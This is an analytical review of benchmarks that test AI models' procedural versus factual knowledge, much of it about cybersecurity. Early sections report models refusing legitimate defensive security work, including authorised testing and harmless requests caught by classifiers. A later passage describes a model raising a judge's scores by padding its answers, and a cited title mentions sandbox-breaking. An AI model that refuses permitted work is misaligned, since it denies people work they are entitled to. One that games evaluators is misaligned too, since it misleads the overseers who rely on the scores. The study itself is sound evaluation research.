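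The largest set of requests comes from a contest in which American student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, examined 2,390 requests for help with this legitimate work. The models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. These figures count vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals.

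| Defensive task | Requests refused (%) |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off ways into a system) | 43.8 |
| Malware analysis | 34.3 |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7 |
| Incident response | 18.9 |
| Log analysis | 0 |

The models refused over two-fifths of the requests about hardening a system but none about reading a log, though both tasks are largely procedural. How close a request is to the subject of attacks seems to matter more than whether it is procedural. The exact rates may be unreliable, though. A classifier that used only the task category predicted refusals barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 57%, which suggests that the categories with high refusal rates contain few of the requests.

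Refusals may have added to the gap in CSEBenchmark, but they are very unlikely to be the main cause. To explain the whole gap, GPT-4o would have had to refuse about 14% of the procedural questions. That isn't far above the 10.2% it refused in the contest, and some of the procedural topics with the worst results are tools for testing a system's defences, which could prompt refusals. But CSEBenchmark asks a model to pick an option, which probably gives it less reason to refuse than a request for help in the middle of an attack. GPT-4o also missed more than a tenth of the questions about the web and about programming, and models did badly on SQL and common Windows commands, though none of these topics gives a model much reason to refuse.

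Refusals can matter much more in hands-on tests than in written ones. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026), models looked for weaknesses in web applications built for the purpose. GPT-5.4 refused in 2 to 3 of 5 runs, although the testing was authorised. It also kept stopping partway through a more structured version of the test, so the researchers left it out of those results. The paper does report a full set of scores for the same model on a written task, judging whether pieces of code were vulnerable, and 70.7% of its verdicts were correct.

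This suggests that refusals can lower a hands-on score while leaving a written one mostly intact. But with only five runs, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 95%. Dahiya and colleagues also have an interest in the result, because they present their own security models and argue that general models aren't ready for this work. They don't split refusals by kind of question, so the study can't show that GPT-5.4 refuses procedural questions in particular.

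### One model with different safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic described Mythos as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable, and when they detect one about cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic ran its own tests of Fable's attack skill in a mode that blocks such requests outright, and Fable made no progress.

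So a model can score zero on a hands-on test even when it has all the knowledge it needs. In this case, the refusal came from the classifier, which stopped the request before the model could answer.

The safeguards also caught harmless requests. Valentina Palmiotti, an IBM security researcher, complained to SC Media that Fable rejected "any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Anthropic said the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Both can be true, since most people don't use Fable for security work.

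Such figures go out of date quickly. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Access also varies by user. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how both companies choose which defenders may use their most capable security models. Since October, Anthropic has offered verified security professionals three levels of access. A score should therefore come with the date, the model's exact name and the safeguards that were active.

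### How testers score refusals

Testers usually count a refusal as a wrong answer, leave the question out, or have a second model answer it. This choice can create or remove a gap between factual and procedural scores. Suppose a model gets 90% of both kinds of question right when it answers, but refuses 2% of the factual questions and 15% of the procedural ones. Counting refusals as wrong gives scores of 88.2% and 76.5%, a gap of 11.7 points. Leaving out the refused questions gives 90% for both. If a second model answers the refused questions and gets 80% of them right, the scores are 89.8% and 88.5%, a gap of 1.3 points.

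| Treatment of refusals | Declarative score (%) | Procedural score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 88.2 | 76.5 | 11.7 |
| Leave them out | 90.0 | 90.0 | 0 |
| Let a second model answer | 89.8 | 88.5 | 1.3 |

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent testers handled refusals by Fable 5. Artificial Analysis included the answers from Opus 4.8, which stepped in on about 8% of tasks. Vals AI published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted refusals as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93.18% with Opus 4.8's answers and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8's answers therefore accounted for almost 38 percentage points of the higher score, which was published under Fable's name.

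GPQA Diamond doesn't test how to carry out tasks, so refusals don't affect only procedural scores. Vals AI also reported that Fable refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. If a model refuses every security question and refusals count as wrong, it scores zero on both factual and procedural questions. The lack of a gap between those scores doesn't mean that the model knows both equally well.

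Leaving out refused questions can also inflate a score, because the remaining ones may be easier. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled entirely by itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, but these results don't show how Fable would have done on those tasks by itself.

Developers and government testers can switch off a model's safeguards. Anthropic did this when it compared how well Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 find known software flaws, and the AI Security Institute did it for GPT-6.2 Astra. This is the best way to measure what a model can do, but the scores may be higher than an ordinary user would get. Testers without that access could report refusal rates separately for declarative and procedural questions. They could also write questions about routine work, such as renewing a certificate, which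 a model is unlikely to refuse.

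## Written questions that separate stating from using and ordering

Most of the scores so far compare questions about different subjects, so a difference in rarity or difficulty can look like a procedural gap. Some researchers avoid this problem by asking several kinds of question about the same concept or procedure. A tester might ask a model to explain what Certbot's deploy hook does, judge whether a script does the same job, find the mistake in a colleague's renewal plan, put the steps in order, and write a whole plan. Because the subject stays the same, a lower score on one kind of question is better evidence about what the model can do with its knowledge.

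### Defining a concept and then using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on defining 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the Shakespearean sonnet, and then on using them. For the second part, the models had to classify examples, generate new ones that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

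In the certificate example, the definition would be that a deploy hook runs a command only after a certificate is renewed. A classifying question might describe a script that reloads Nginx whenever the renewal command reports success, and ask whether the script does the same job as the hook. It doesn't, because the command also reports success when no certificate was due for renewal. A generating question would ask the model to write a working hook, and an editing question would ask it to fix the script.

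The researchers' argument is about why exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and those ways are predictable. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and also write faulty haikus, so the definition reveals the mistake. More formally, an interpretation *f* marks every possible example or statement *x* as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* with this property:

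if *f* is a human interpretation and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly understands the concept. The same inference works for a language model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. A model that answers them correctly but misunderstands the concept has what the researchers call potemkin understanding, named after the fake Potemkin villages.

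The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but did much worse at using them:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

These rates cover only the concepts that a model had defined correctly. Blind guessing gets half of the classifying questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate on that task to make 1 mean "no better than guessing". A score of 0.55 therefore means that about 28% of the answers were wrong. The rates also varied widely between models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failing 23% of the generating tasks and Qwen2-VL failing 62%.

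One objection is that a definition is too weak a keystone, even for people. Ryle's bad chess player could recite every maxim, and many students can define iambic pentameter but can't write a line of it. Mancoridis and colleagues responded by also requiring some correct classifications before they credited a model with the keystone, which improved later performance only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then classified ten more examples correctly. A model that gets 90% of such questions right would answer all ten correctly only about 35% of the time.

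The tasks may also be hard for people who know the definition. The researchers respond with examples of mistakes that nobody who knew it would make, but they have no human scores. Some of the answers marked correct are also debatable. For the psychological biases, experts labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and two careful readers could easily disagree about which bias a post shows.

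The researchers think the models hold conflicting ideas of the same concept. To test this, they had a model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but DeepSeek-R1 did so only 2% of the time. R1 still failed 39% of the generating tasks and 52% of the editing tasks, so conflicting ideas probably don't explain most of its failures. It may have misunderstood some concepts consistently, missed the extra constraints, or disagreed with debatable labels.

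In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and marked their own answers. They got about 31% of the marks wrong. The paper calls its rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve a wrong answer. But a marking error doesn't always show a misunderstanding. In the paper's own example, Claude correctly works out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejects the answer.

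By Bloom's revised taxonomy, the test covers only conceptual knowledge and varies the operation, from remembering to applying and creating. The results are good evidence that these older models could state ideas they couldn't reliably use. But the test contains no procedures, so the results don't show that procedures are harder for models than facts.

### Finding a missing, wrong or misplaced step

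Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *STEPBENCH*, turned 6,885 how-to procedures from the website wikiHow into several kinds of question each. The procedures cover 81 categories of mostly everyday tasks, and half of them have four steps or fewer. A certificate renewal could have these four:

1. Test Nginx's configuration.
2. Renew the certificate.
3. Reload Nginx.
4. Check which certificate visitors get.

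| Form | What the model receives | How it could succeed without knowing the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | Steps 1, 2 and 4, a gap, and four options | Rule out the options that belong to other tasks |
| Wrong step | The list with "clear the browser's history" in place of step 3 | Spot the line that doesn't fit the topic |
| Ordering | All four steps, shuffled | Use clues in the wording, since "check" often comes last |
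| Next step | Steps 1 and 2 | Write something vague that the judge accepts |

StepBench also has questions that always leave out the last step, and a task in which the model writes the full plan from the goal alone. The wrong options in the multiple-choice questions are real steps from other procedures. One closely resembles the right answer, one comes from the same category, and one comes from a different category.

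| Model | Last step (%) | Missing step (%) | Wrong step (%) | Exact order (%) | Next step (%) | Full plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.7 | 73.6 | 66.5 | 63.0 | 79.7 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.8 | 78.2 | 71.1 | 58.7 | 77.0 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.7 | 30.5 | 57.3 | 48.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 | 26.3 | 48.0 | 16.0 | 50.4 | 53.6 |

Guessing earns 25% on the last-step and missing-step questions, so Llama-3.1-8B shows no sign of knowing the answers to either.

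Rahmani and colleagues conclude that ordering is the hardest task, because even the best model got the exact order only 63% of the time. But the same model wrote an acceptable full plan 92% of the time, which suggests it usually knew what comes first. The marking probably explains much of the difference. An ordering answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, and many procedures have more than one good order. In the certificate example, an administrator can test the configuration before or after the renewal, as long as both come before the reload. A fairer marking scheme would list the rules that matter and accept any answer that obeys them. In this example the rules are test before reload, renew before reload, and reload before check, and two of the 24 possible orders obey them.

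The reference answers also contain mistakes. GPT-4.1 removed steps it classed as unnecessary and rearranged others. People reviewed 200 of the resulting procedures, and a majority of reviewers approved only 81.5% of them, so a model could lose marks for correct answers on the rest. Some failures are also due only to format. In one configuration, Gemini 3 Flash gave 440 ordering answers, about 6% of the total, in a form that the marking software couldn't read.

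GPT-5.6 Sol ordered 86.8% of two-step procedures correctly but only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. The drop seems to occur mostly because longer lists give the model more chances to make the same kind of mistake. A nine-step list has eight pairs of neighbouring steps. If the model had an 86.8% chance of getting each pair right, independently of the others, it would get the whole list right 32% of the time (0.868⁸). This is only a rough check, because the pairs aren't independent.

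The wrong-step questions have a different weakness. The wrong step always comes from another procedure, so a model can identify it by topic alone. A reload placed before the renewal would test know-how much better, because every step would belong to the topic and only the order would be wrong. Results also varied with the position of the wrong step. Qwen3-4B, a small model, found it 27% of the time when it came first and 60% when it came last. The procedures in the two groups differ, but a habit of choosing later steps could produce the same pattern.

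Across the 14 model configurations, the ranking by ordering score almost matched the ranking by full-plan score, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the questions can give an early indication of how well a model writes plans. That may work for ranking models, but it isn't evidence that ordering in particular makes for good plans, because scores for choosing the last step had a correlation of 0.95 with full-plan scores, and strong models tend to do better at everything. There are also exceptions, such as Qwen3-4B, which got 38% of the orders right but wrote acceptable plans only 11% of the time.

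The researchers repeated the test on 214 procedures that wikiHow published in 2026. After they matched the old and new sets for category and length, the average scores for choosing steps and finding wrong ones fell by at most 1.4 points. Scores for ordering fell by 8.3 points and scores for full plans by 16.2. The models may have remembered some of the older procedures, which would help most when they had to write a plan unaided. But the new goals also average 7 words instead of 11, so they give the models less information.

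StepBench has no questions about facts or concepts, so it can't measure the gap between factual and procedural performance. Such questions would be easy to add. For the certificate, one could ask a model why Nginx needs a reload, then compare its answers with those it gives about the steps.

### Writing out the whole procedure

The question forms above mostly test whether a model can endorse, recall or order steps that somebody else has written. Writing a plan from scratch is harder to fake, and it is also what many users want. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that about 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations ask for how-to advice.

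The researchers built their test from 980,000 web pages that a classifier had labelled as tutorials. GPT-4.1 extracted a goal and a list of steps from each suitable page, and software discarded lists with fewer than five or more than 15 steps. GPT-4.1 then removed unsuitable procedures, rewrote each goal to be more specific, and listed the resources the steps mention. This produced 351,162 procedures, and the researchers took 7,000 of them for the test, 500 from each of 14 topics. The process cost $5,717.

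The model receives the goal, the resources and the number of steps, and has to write exactly that many one-sentence steps. In the certificate example, the goal might be to serve a renewed certificate to visitors of an Nginx site. The hints make answers easier to compare, but they also reveal part of the procedure. If the resource list includes a deploy hook, the model no longer has to come up with one.

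A second model then checks for a critical failure, which is a fault that prevents the user from reaching the goal or makes the instructions unusable. Leaving the reload out of a renewal plan would be a critical failure, but adding a harmless step, such as noting the new expiry date, would not. StepBench uses the same approach for its full plans. In one example, a plan for checking how long a Linux computer has been running left out an option from the reference command. The judge accepted the plan because the shorter command still gives the information.

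This solves the problem of multiple valid answers only if the judge is reliable. Three people labelled 200 plans, and the researchers compared the judges with the majority view. GPT-5 agreed with the majority 83% of the time. The published scores come from a small model trained to imitate GPT-5, which agreed 80.5% of the time. Individual people agreed with the other two in 85% to 88% of cases, so the task is hard for people too. In an early pilot, some annotators treated any difference from the reference as critical, while others missed obvious failures in well-written plans.

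| Model | Plans without a critical failure (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.2 |

The judge's mistakes blur these differences. It accepted 81.4% of the plans that people considered sound and also 20.4% of those that people considered faulty. If those rates held for every model, and a share *p* of a model's plans were really sound, its score would be

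0.814*p* + 0.204(1 − *p*) = 0.204 + 0.61*p*

GPT-5's score of 68% would then mean that 78% of its plans are sound, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 56% would mean that about 59% are. The gap would be nearly 20 points instead of 12. This correction is rough because the rates clearly don't hold for every model. They would make any score below 20% impossible, yet the weakest models score less than 1%. StepBench has the opposite problem, since its judge accepted 84.8% of sound plans in the human check but 92.1% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol.

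A model can also raise its score by writing more. Chang and colleagues used the judge's verdicts as a reward to train Qwen3-8B, which had scored 38.5%. The score rose to 48.6% when a second reward kept the answers at the length of the references. Without that reward, the answers became about 50% longer and the score rose to 67%, almost as high as GPT-5's. The judge probably gives detailed answers higher scores even when the detail adds little, since a small model is very unlikely to have suddenly learned that many procedures.

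As with ordering, longer procedures are harder. Each extra step reduced the odds of an acceptable plan by about 15% for GPT-5 and 26% for an earlier version of Qwen3-8B, after controlling for topic, resources and answer length.

How2Everything also tested whether a model writes procedures better after reading them more often. The researchers gave OLMo 3 7B extra training in which it read some tutorials up to ten times, then tested it on procedures from them. Ten readings made the model far better at predicting the tutorials' text, but it scored only 16.5% on writing the procedures, compared with 17.3% after one reading and 14.0% for tutorials it hadn't read in that training. This fits the earlier evidence that repeating the same text does little to make knowledge usable.

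However, none of these scores is strong evidence of how well models handle security tools. The filters removed procedures that depend on a particular product or require the user to work with an app, a website or a terminal, because the judge couldn't check them and they change too often. Renewing a certificate with Certbot would be excluded because it depends on a particular product and requires a terminal. The remaining procedures depend more on general methods and less on arbitrary commands, which are probably the hardest part of administrative work for a model.

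### Marking each step

Marking a plan only as a whole doesn't show where it went wrong. Chen and Qu (2026) tried marking every step in *InvestPhilBench*. Its 243 questions are about how nine well-known investors make decisions, and range from recalling a principle to applying an investor's whole method to a new case. Many of the methods are checklists in which a step can end the process. For example, Warren Buffett first asks whether he understands the business, and goes no further if he doesn't.

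Renewing a certificate involves similar decisions. If no certificate is due, the administrator can stop, and if the renewal fails, reloading Nginx won't help. An answer that lists every step but leaves out these conditions shows that the model can state the procedure, but not that it could follow it.

The step-level measure gives zero for a step that the answer doesn't mention. Otherwise, the mark is

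(1 + *v* + *e*)/3

where *v* is 1 if the answer makes the right decision at that step and 0 if not, and *e* is the share of the required details that it includes. The average over all steps is the final score. The test also has a composite score, for which a judge rates the answer as a whole on the order of the steps, the stopping conditions, the sources, and how well it keeps the investor's ideas distinct from other people's.

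These are the scores for reconstructing an investor's method from memory:

| Model | Composite score | Step-level score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.932 | 0.770 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.906 | 0.774 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.677 | 0.768 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.421 | 0.501 |

Chen and Qu conclude that the composite score rewards fluent writing and hides a weakness in procedures. The first two rows seem to support this, but both Gemini models scored higher on the step-level measure than on the composite. The two scores are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure a gap. A score of 0.77 also doesn't mean that 77% of the steps were right, because an answer that names every step and makes every decision correctly, but gives only 31% of the details, would get the same score.

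The table shows that the choice of measure matters. The first three models differ widely on the composite score but score almost the same on the steps. Someone who saw only the composite score would conclude that Claude Sonnet 4.6 knows these methods much better than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but the step-level scores don't support that.

Even this comparison is preliminary, as Chen and Qu say. One model judged the answers from Claude and GPT-5.5, and a stricter one judged those from the Gemini models. The step-level scores in the table come from at most 27 questions per model. A person marked 100 answers, and those marks correlated with the composite score at 0.72, but nobody has yet checked the step-level scores this way. The study also has no human baseline.

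Results from the same project reversed between its pilot and a later run, which is a good reason for caution. In the pilot, which used 20 questions and four older models, scores were 16 points lower on questions about reconstructing a whole method than on questions about putting a single principle into practice. In the later run, with 188 questions and newer models, all four models scored between 1.6 and 4 points higher on the whole-method questions. Chen and Qu now attribute the pilot's apparent procedural gap to its models and scoring. Chance could also have produced much of the gap, because the pilot averaged only two or three questions per level.

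The most promising idea in InvestPhilBench, which the paper has not yet tested at scale, is to change a detail of a case so that the same method leads to a different decision. Under Buffett's checklist, a software company priced at ten times its yearly revenue is too expensive, but at three times it passes. A model that has memorised "decline" will get the second case wrong. For the certificate example, the tester could describe two servers on which the renewal command reported success, one that needs a reload because it has a new certificate and one that doesn't because no renewal was due.

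### Writing matched questions

All these forms work best when they come from the same description of a procedure. In *Constructing Evaluation Datasets for Procedural Reasoning*, Elshabrawy, Dass and Goel (2026) compared three ways to write such questions for 23 topics in a university AI course. Each topic had a lesson transcript and a structured description of the goals, methods, conditions and relevant facts. A language model wrote 690 questions, 230 with each method.

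The most reliable method was to write the questions from the structured description and use the transcript only for wording. The description fully supported the answers to 96.5% of these questions, and 92.6% of them also made sense without the lesson. Questions written from the transcript first sounded more like a student's, but more of them relied on things like "the example", which someone reading only the question wouldn't have. The third method, which drew on both sources equally, had the most unsupported answers. A language model did the checking, without a full expert review, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Elshabrawy and colleagues didn't test any models on the questions.

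A structured description of the renewal would include the goal (visitors get the new certificate), the steps, the condition that the reload follows an actual renewal, and the reason Nginx needs a reload. A tester could write every form of question from this description, including the factual and conceptual ones that StepBench and How2Everything lack. The questions need careful wording, and each should go into a separate conversation, because one question can give away the answer to another. For example, a model that has just explained why Nginx needs a reload is unlikely to leave the reload out of its next answer.

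| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Define a concept, then use it | A model can state an idea correctly and still misapply it | Whether procedures are harder than facts, or whether people would make the same mistakes |
| Choose the missing step | The model recognises a step that fits between the others | Whether it would have thought of that step without the options |
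| Find the wrong step | The model notices a step that doesn't belong | Whether it would notice a correct step in the wrong place, unless the tester includes such errors |
| Put the steps in order | The model can sequence steps it already has | Whether a different order is really a mistake, unless the marking allows for valid alternatives |
| Write the whole plan | The model can recall or work out the steps and combine them | Where its knowledge fails, or what it would do when a command returns an error |
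| Mark each step | Which steps, decisions and details the answer lacks | Whether the plan as a whole would work, since an answer can earn most of the marks and still omit the one step that matters |
| Change a condition so that the answer changes | The model applies the procedure to the case and hasn't just memorised the usual answer | Whether it would notice the condition on a real server, where nobody points it out |

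## Tests that supply the missing knowledge or let the model act

When a model writes a certificate renewal plan that leaves out the server reload, the plan alone doesn't show why. The model may lack the information that Nginx keeps using the old certificate, or it may have that information but fail to infer that the server needs a reload. A tester can try to find out which by supplying one piece of information and asking again.

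### Four versions of the same question

The full design has four versions of each question. The first gives the model only the question. The second adds the relevant facts, for example that Nginx keeps using a certificate it has already loaded. The third adds the steps instead: renew the certificate, get the web server to load it, then check what visitors receive. The fourth adds both the facts and the steps. The scores below are invented to show how the comparisons work.

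| The model receives | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) | What the score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 40% | 40% | The starting point |
| Question and facts | 65% | 45% | Compared with the question alone, how much facts help by themselves |
| Question and steps | 45% | 70% | Compared with the question alone, how much steps help by themselves |
| Question, facts and steps | 80% | 80% | Compared with facts alone, what steps add; compared with steps alone, what facts add |

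An ordinary test would give these two models the same score, but Model A mostly needs facts and Model B mostly needs steps. Steps alone add only 5 points to Model A's score, but they add 15 once it has the facts, so a test without the combined version in the last row would underestimate how much the steps help. Both models still fail 20% of the questions when given both facts and steps. Those failures need another explanation, such as the mistakes in carrying out a known plan that Sinha and colleagues measured.

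Hints that contain only factual or only procedural knowledge are hard to write. The fact that Nginx ignores a new certificate until someone reloads the server almost gives away the step. The step "set a deploy hook that reloads Nginx" also reveals that Certbot has deploy hooks. A test's result can depend heavily on how the tester writes the hints.

A higher score with hints also doesn't prove that the model lacked the information. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) extracted general facts from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about science questions and gave them to smaller models. These facts raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, from 35% to 47%, but facts extracted from its own reasoning didn't help.

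The researchers then trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical reasoning. The original model scored 64% on another test, MMLU-Pro, when given facts from the trained version's reasoning, and 59% when given facts from its own. But when the researchers asked about the supplied facts directly, the original model answered 82.5% of the questions correctly and the trained version 81.5%. So the original model could already recall most of the facts when asked, but failed to use them when they were needed, much like Ryle's chess player. Testers need direct questions like these to distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to recall it at the right moment.

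### Whether facts or steps help more

Two studies tested whether facts or steps help models more and reached opposite conclusions. Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Cognitive Analysis*, used all four versions. They had GPT-4 split the reasoning behind each answer into independent facts and a general strategy. A list of facts in the right order could reveal the steps, so they mixed in unrelated facts and shuffled the list. They tested 32 models on 13 sets of questions about arithmetic, school mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. Eleven of the models seem to be snapshots of a single model during its training, so the group is less varied than 32 separate models would be.

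Their measure is the share of errors that a hint removes. If *e*₀ is the error rate without the hint and *e*₁ the rate with it, the score is

(*e*₀ − *e*₁)/*e*₀

A hint that cuts the error rate from 40% to 30% removes a quarter of the errors. The published averages go up to 7.69, so they must be on some other scale, which the paper doesn't state. They can still be compared with one another.

| Questions | Steps | Facts | Both |
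|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (elementary arithmetic) | 5.14 | 2.15 | 6.68 |
| MATH, level 3 (high-school mathematics) | 1.33 | 4.52 | 6.07 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.64 | 3.46 | 3.56 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −0.01 | 2.61 | 2.50 |

Facts helped more than steps on ten of the 13 sets according to the published scores, although the count in the text is nine. One of the ten is nearly a tie. Steps helped more only on the two elementary arithmetic sets and one of the common-sense sets. On the social science questions, steps added almost nothing once the model had the facts.

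Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, found the reverse. Their main project was a store of 32 million short procedures that a model can look up while reasoning, but they first ran a smaller test of the two kinds of hint. GPT-5.2 wrote a short paragraph of facts and another of steps for each question, with instructions not to reveal the answer or compute anything. The researchers gave these to three models, each in an ordinary version and a version trained to reason at length. Averaged over the six versions, the gains in percentage points were:

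| Test | Gain from facts | Gain from steps |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 14.1 | 15.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 5.2 | 6.9 |

Steps helped more than facts in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and test, and gave every model a higher average. But the averages differ by only 0.8 to 3.3 points. The largest difference comes mostly from AIME, where the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-7B gained 16.7 points from steps and 9.6 from facts. AIME has only 30 problems, so that gap is about two problems.

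### What could explain the reversal

The difference in measures can't be the reason. For any one model and test, both measures are calculated from the same error rate, so the hint that removes the larger share of errors also adds more percentage points.

The tasks probably explain part of the difference. Many of Li and colleagues' questions can be answered with little more than a fact, so supplying the relevant fact almost supplies the answer, whereas competition mathematics and programming require a longer solution. But this doesn't explain why facts helped more than steps on their high-school mathematics questions and less on elementary arithmetic. Li and colleagues suggest that their models, mostly from 2023, were too weak to follow a complicated plan.

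The AIME results give this idea a little support. The ordinary versions of the two smaller models gained slightly more from facts, though by less than one problem, while their reasoning versions gained more from steps. In the 2024 results, the ability to use facts also improved faster with model size than the ability to use steps. If strength alone mattered, newer models should benefit even more from facts. Training a model to reason at length may matter more than its size.

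How the researchers wrote the hints seems at least as important. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 extracted the facts from the reasoning behind a known answer, so they were exactly the ones needed. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for background that "might be relevant" and told it not to explain how the facts related to the question. For the steps, they asked for a "hint to solving the problem". This difference alone could give steps a small advantage. Giving the same models both sets of hints on the same questions would show how much it matters.

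Neither experiment is good evidence about security procedures. The steps were general strategies, such as breaking a problem into parts and checking the result, and GPT-5.2's instructions ruled out concrete numbers. Such a hint might lead a model to check that the web server has loaded the new certificate, but it wouldn't include the name of the Certbot setting, `--deploy-hook`.

### Filling the gaps that CSEBenchmark found

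After testing models on CSEBenchmark, Wang and colleagues tried supplying them with security knowledge. For each of four models, they collected the questions and answers on every topic where the model had scored below 90%. They then gave the model other security tests and repeated the questions it got wrong, this time with retrieval, in which software searched the collection for the five most relevant entries and added them to the prompt.

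In two of the tests, VulDetectBench and SecLLMHolmes, the model judges whether code contains a security flaw. In the third, CTI-RCM, the model reads a description of a flaw and assigns the flaw to a standard category. The table shows the number of wrong answers before and after retrieval and, in brackets, the share corrected.

| Model | VulDetectBench | SecLLMHolmes | CTI-RCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 495 → 108 (78%) | 65 → 45 (31%) | 758 → 701 (8%) |
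| Llama-3.1-8B | 373 → 59 (84%) | 59 → 44 (25%) | 434 → 370 (15%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 439 → 311 (29%) | 66 → 50 (24%) | 350 → 315 (10%) |
| GPT-4o | 405 → 343 (15%) | 73 → 55 (25%) | 248 → 226 (9%) |

The researchers conclude that filling the gaps improves performance. The experiment can't show this, because they retested only the questions that a model had got wrong. On those questions a score can only stay the same or rise. Suppose a model originally gets a share *a* of all questions right. The added text then corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *b* of its right ones. Its new score is

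*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The published results give *a* and *c* but not *b*. On CTI-RCM, GPT-4o answered 752 of 1,000 questions correctly, and retrieval corrected 22 of its wrong answers. If the added text also made 22 of the right answers wrong (about 3% of them), accuracy did not improve.

When a question has only two possible answers, a model that guesses blindly will correct about half its mistakes by chance when asked again. Llama-3.2-3B made 495 mistakes on 1,000 VulDetectBench questions, about as many as guessing would produce if the questions are yes-or-no. On SecLLMHolmes, all four models got roughly half or more of the 120 cases wrong.

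Other research suggests that such answers are often close to guesses. In *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025), most of the 13 models were right 50% to 55% of the time when they judged pieces of code without the surrounding program. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (2023), Ullah, Han and colleagues built SecLLMHolmes and found that all eight of their models changed some answers between runs. Harmless edits, such as renaming a variable, led GPT-4 to a wrong answer in 17% of cases.

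The model could correct 78% or 84% of its errors on VulDetectBench by switching from mostly giving one answer to mostly giving the other. Blind guessing would correct only about half. If half the programs in a test have a flaw, a model that always answers "no flaw" scores 50%. If added text about security makes it always answer "flaw", it corrects all its mistakes but gets every other program wrong, so it still scores 50%. The smaller corrections on CTI-RCM may be more trustworthy, because a random guess among many categories is unlikely to be right.

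A better experiment would retest every question with the retrieved entries and, for comparison, with nothing added and with equally long entries on topics the model already knows. Retesting with nothing added would show how many answers change by chance, and the entries on known topics would show the effect of extra security text. To learn anything about the procedural gap, the tester would also have to supply declarative and procedural entries separately. Wang and colleagues searched all of a model's weak topics together, and in their examples a definition helped with CTI-RCM while entries about handling pointers helped with code.

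### How a hands-on test works

In a written test, a model may have all the facts and steps it needs, but it doesn't have to deal with commands that fail. A hands-on test has a starting state, a set of permitted tools, and a check of the final state. For certificate renewal, the starting state could be a practice server running Nginx with a certificate about to expire. The testers would also have to set up a practice certificate authority, since a real one wouldn't issue a certificate for a made-up site. The model would get a command line and a limit on time or number of actions.

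When the agent has finished, a program checks which certificate visitors get. The agent can pass either by reloading Nginx by hand or by setting up a deploy hook, so the test doesn't need a reference plan or a second model as judge. But an agent that reloads by hand will pass even though the problem will return at the next renewal. If the task was to fix the problem permanently, the program should trigger another renewal and check again.

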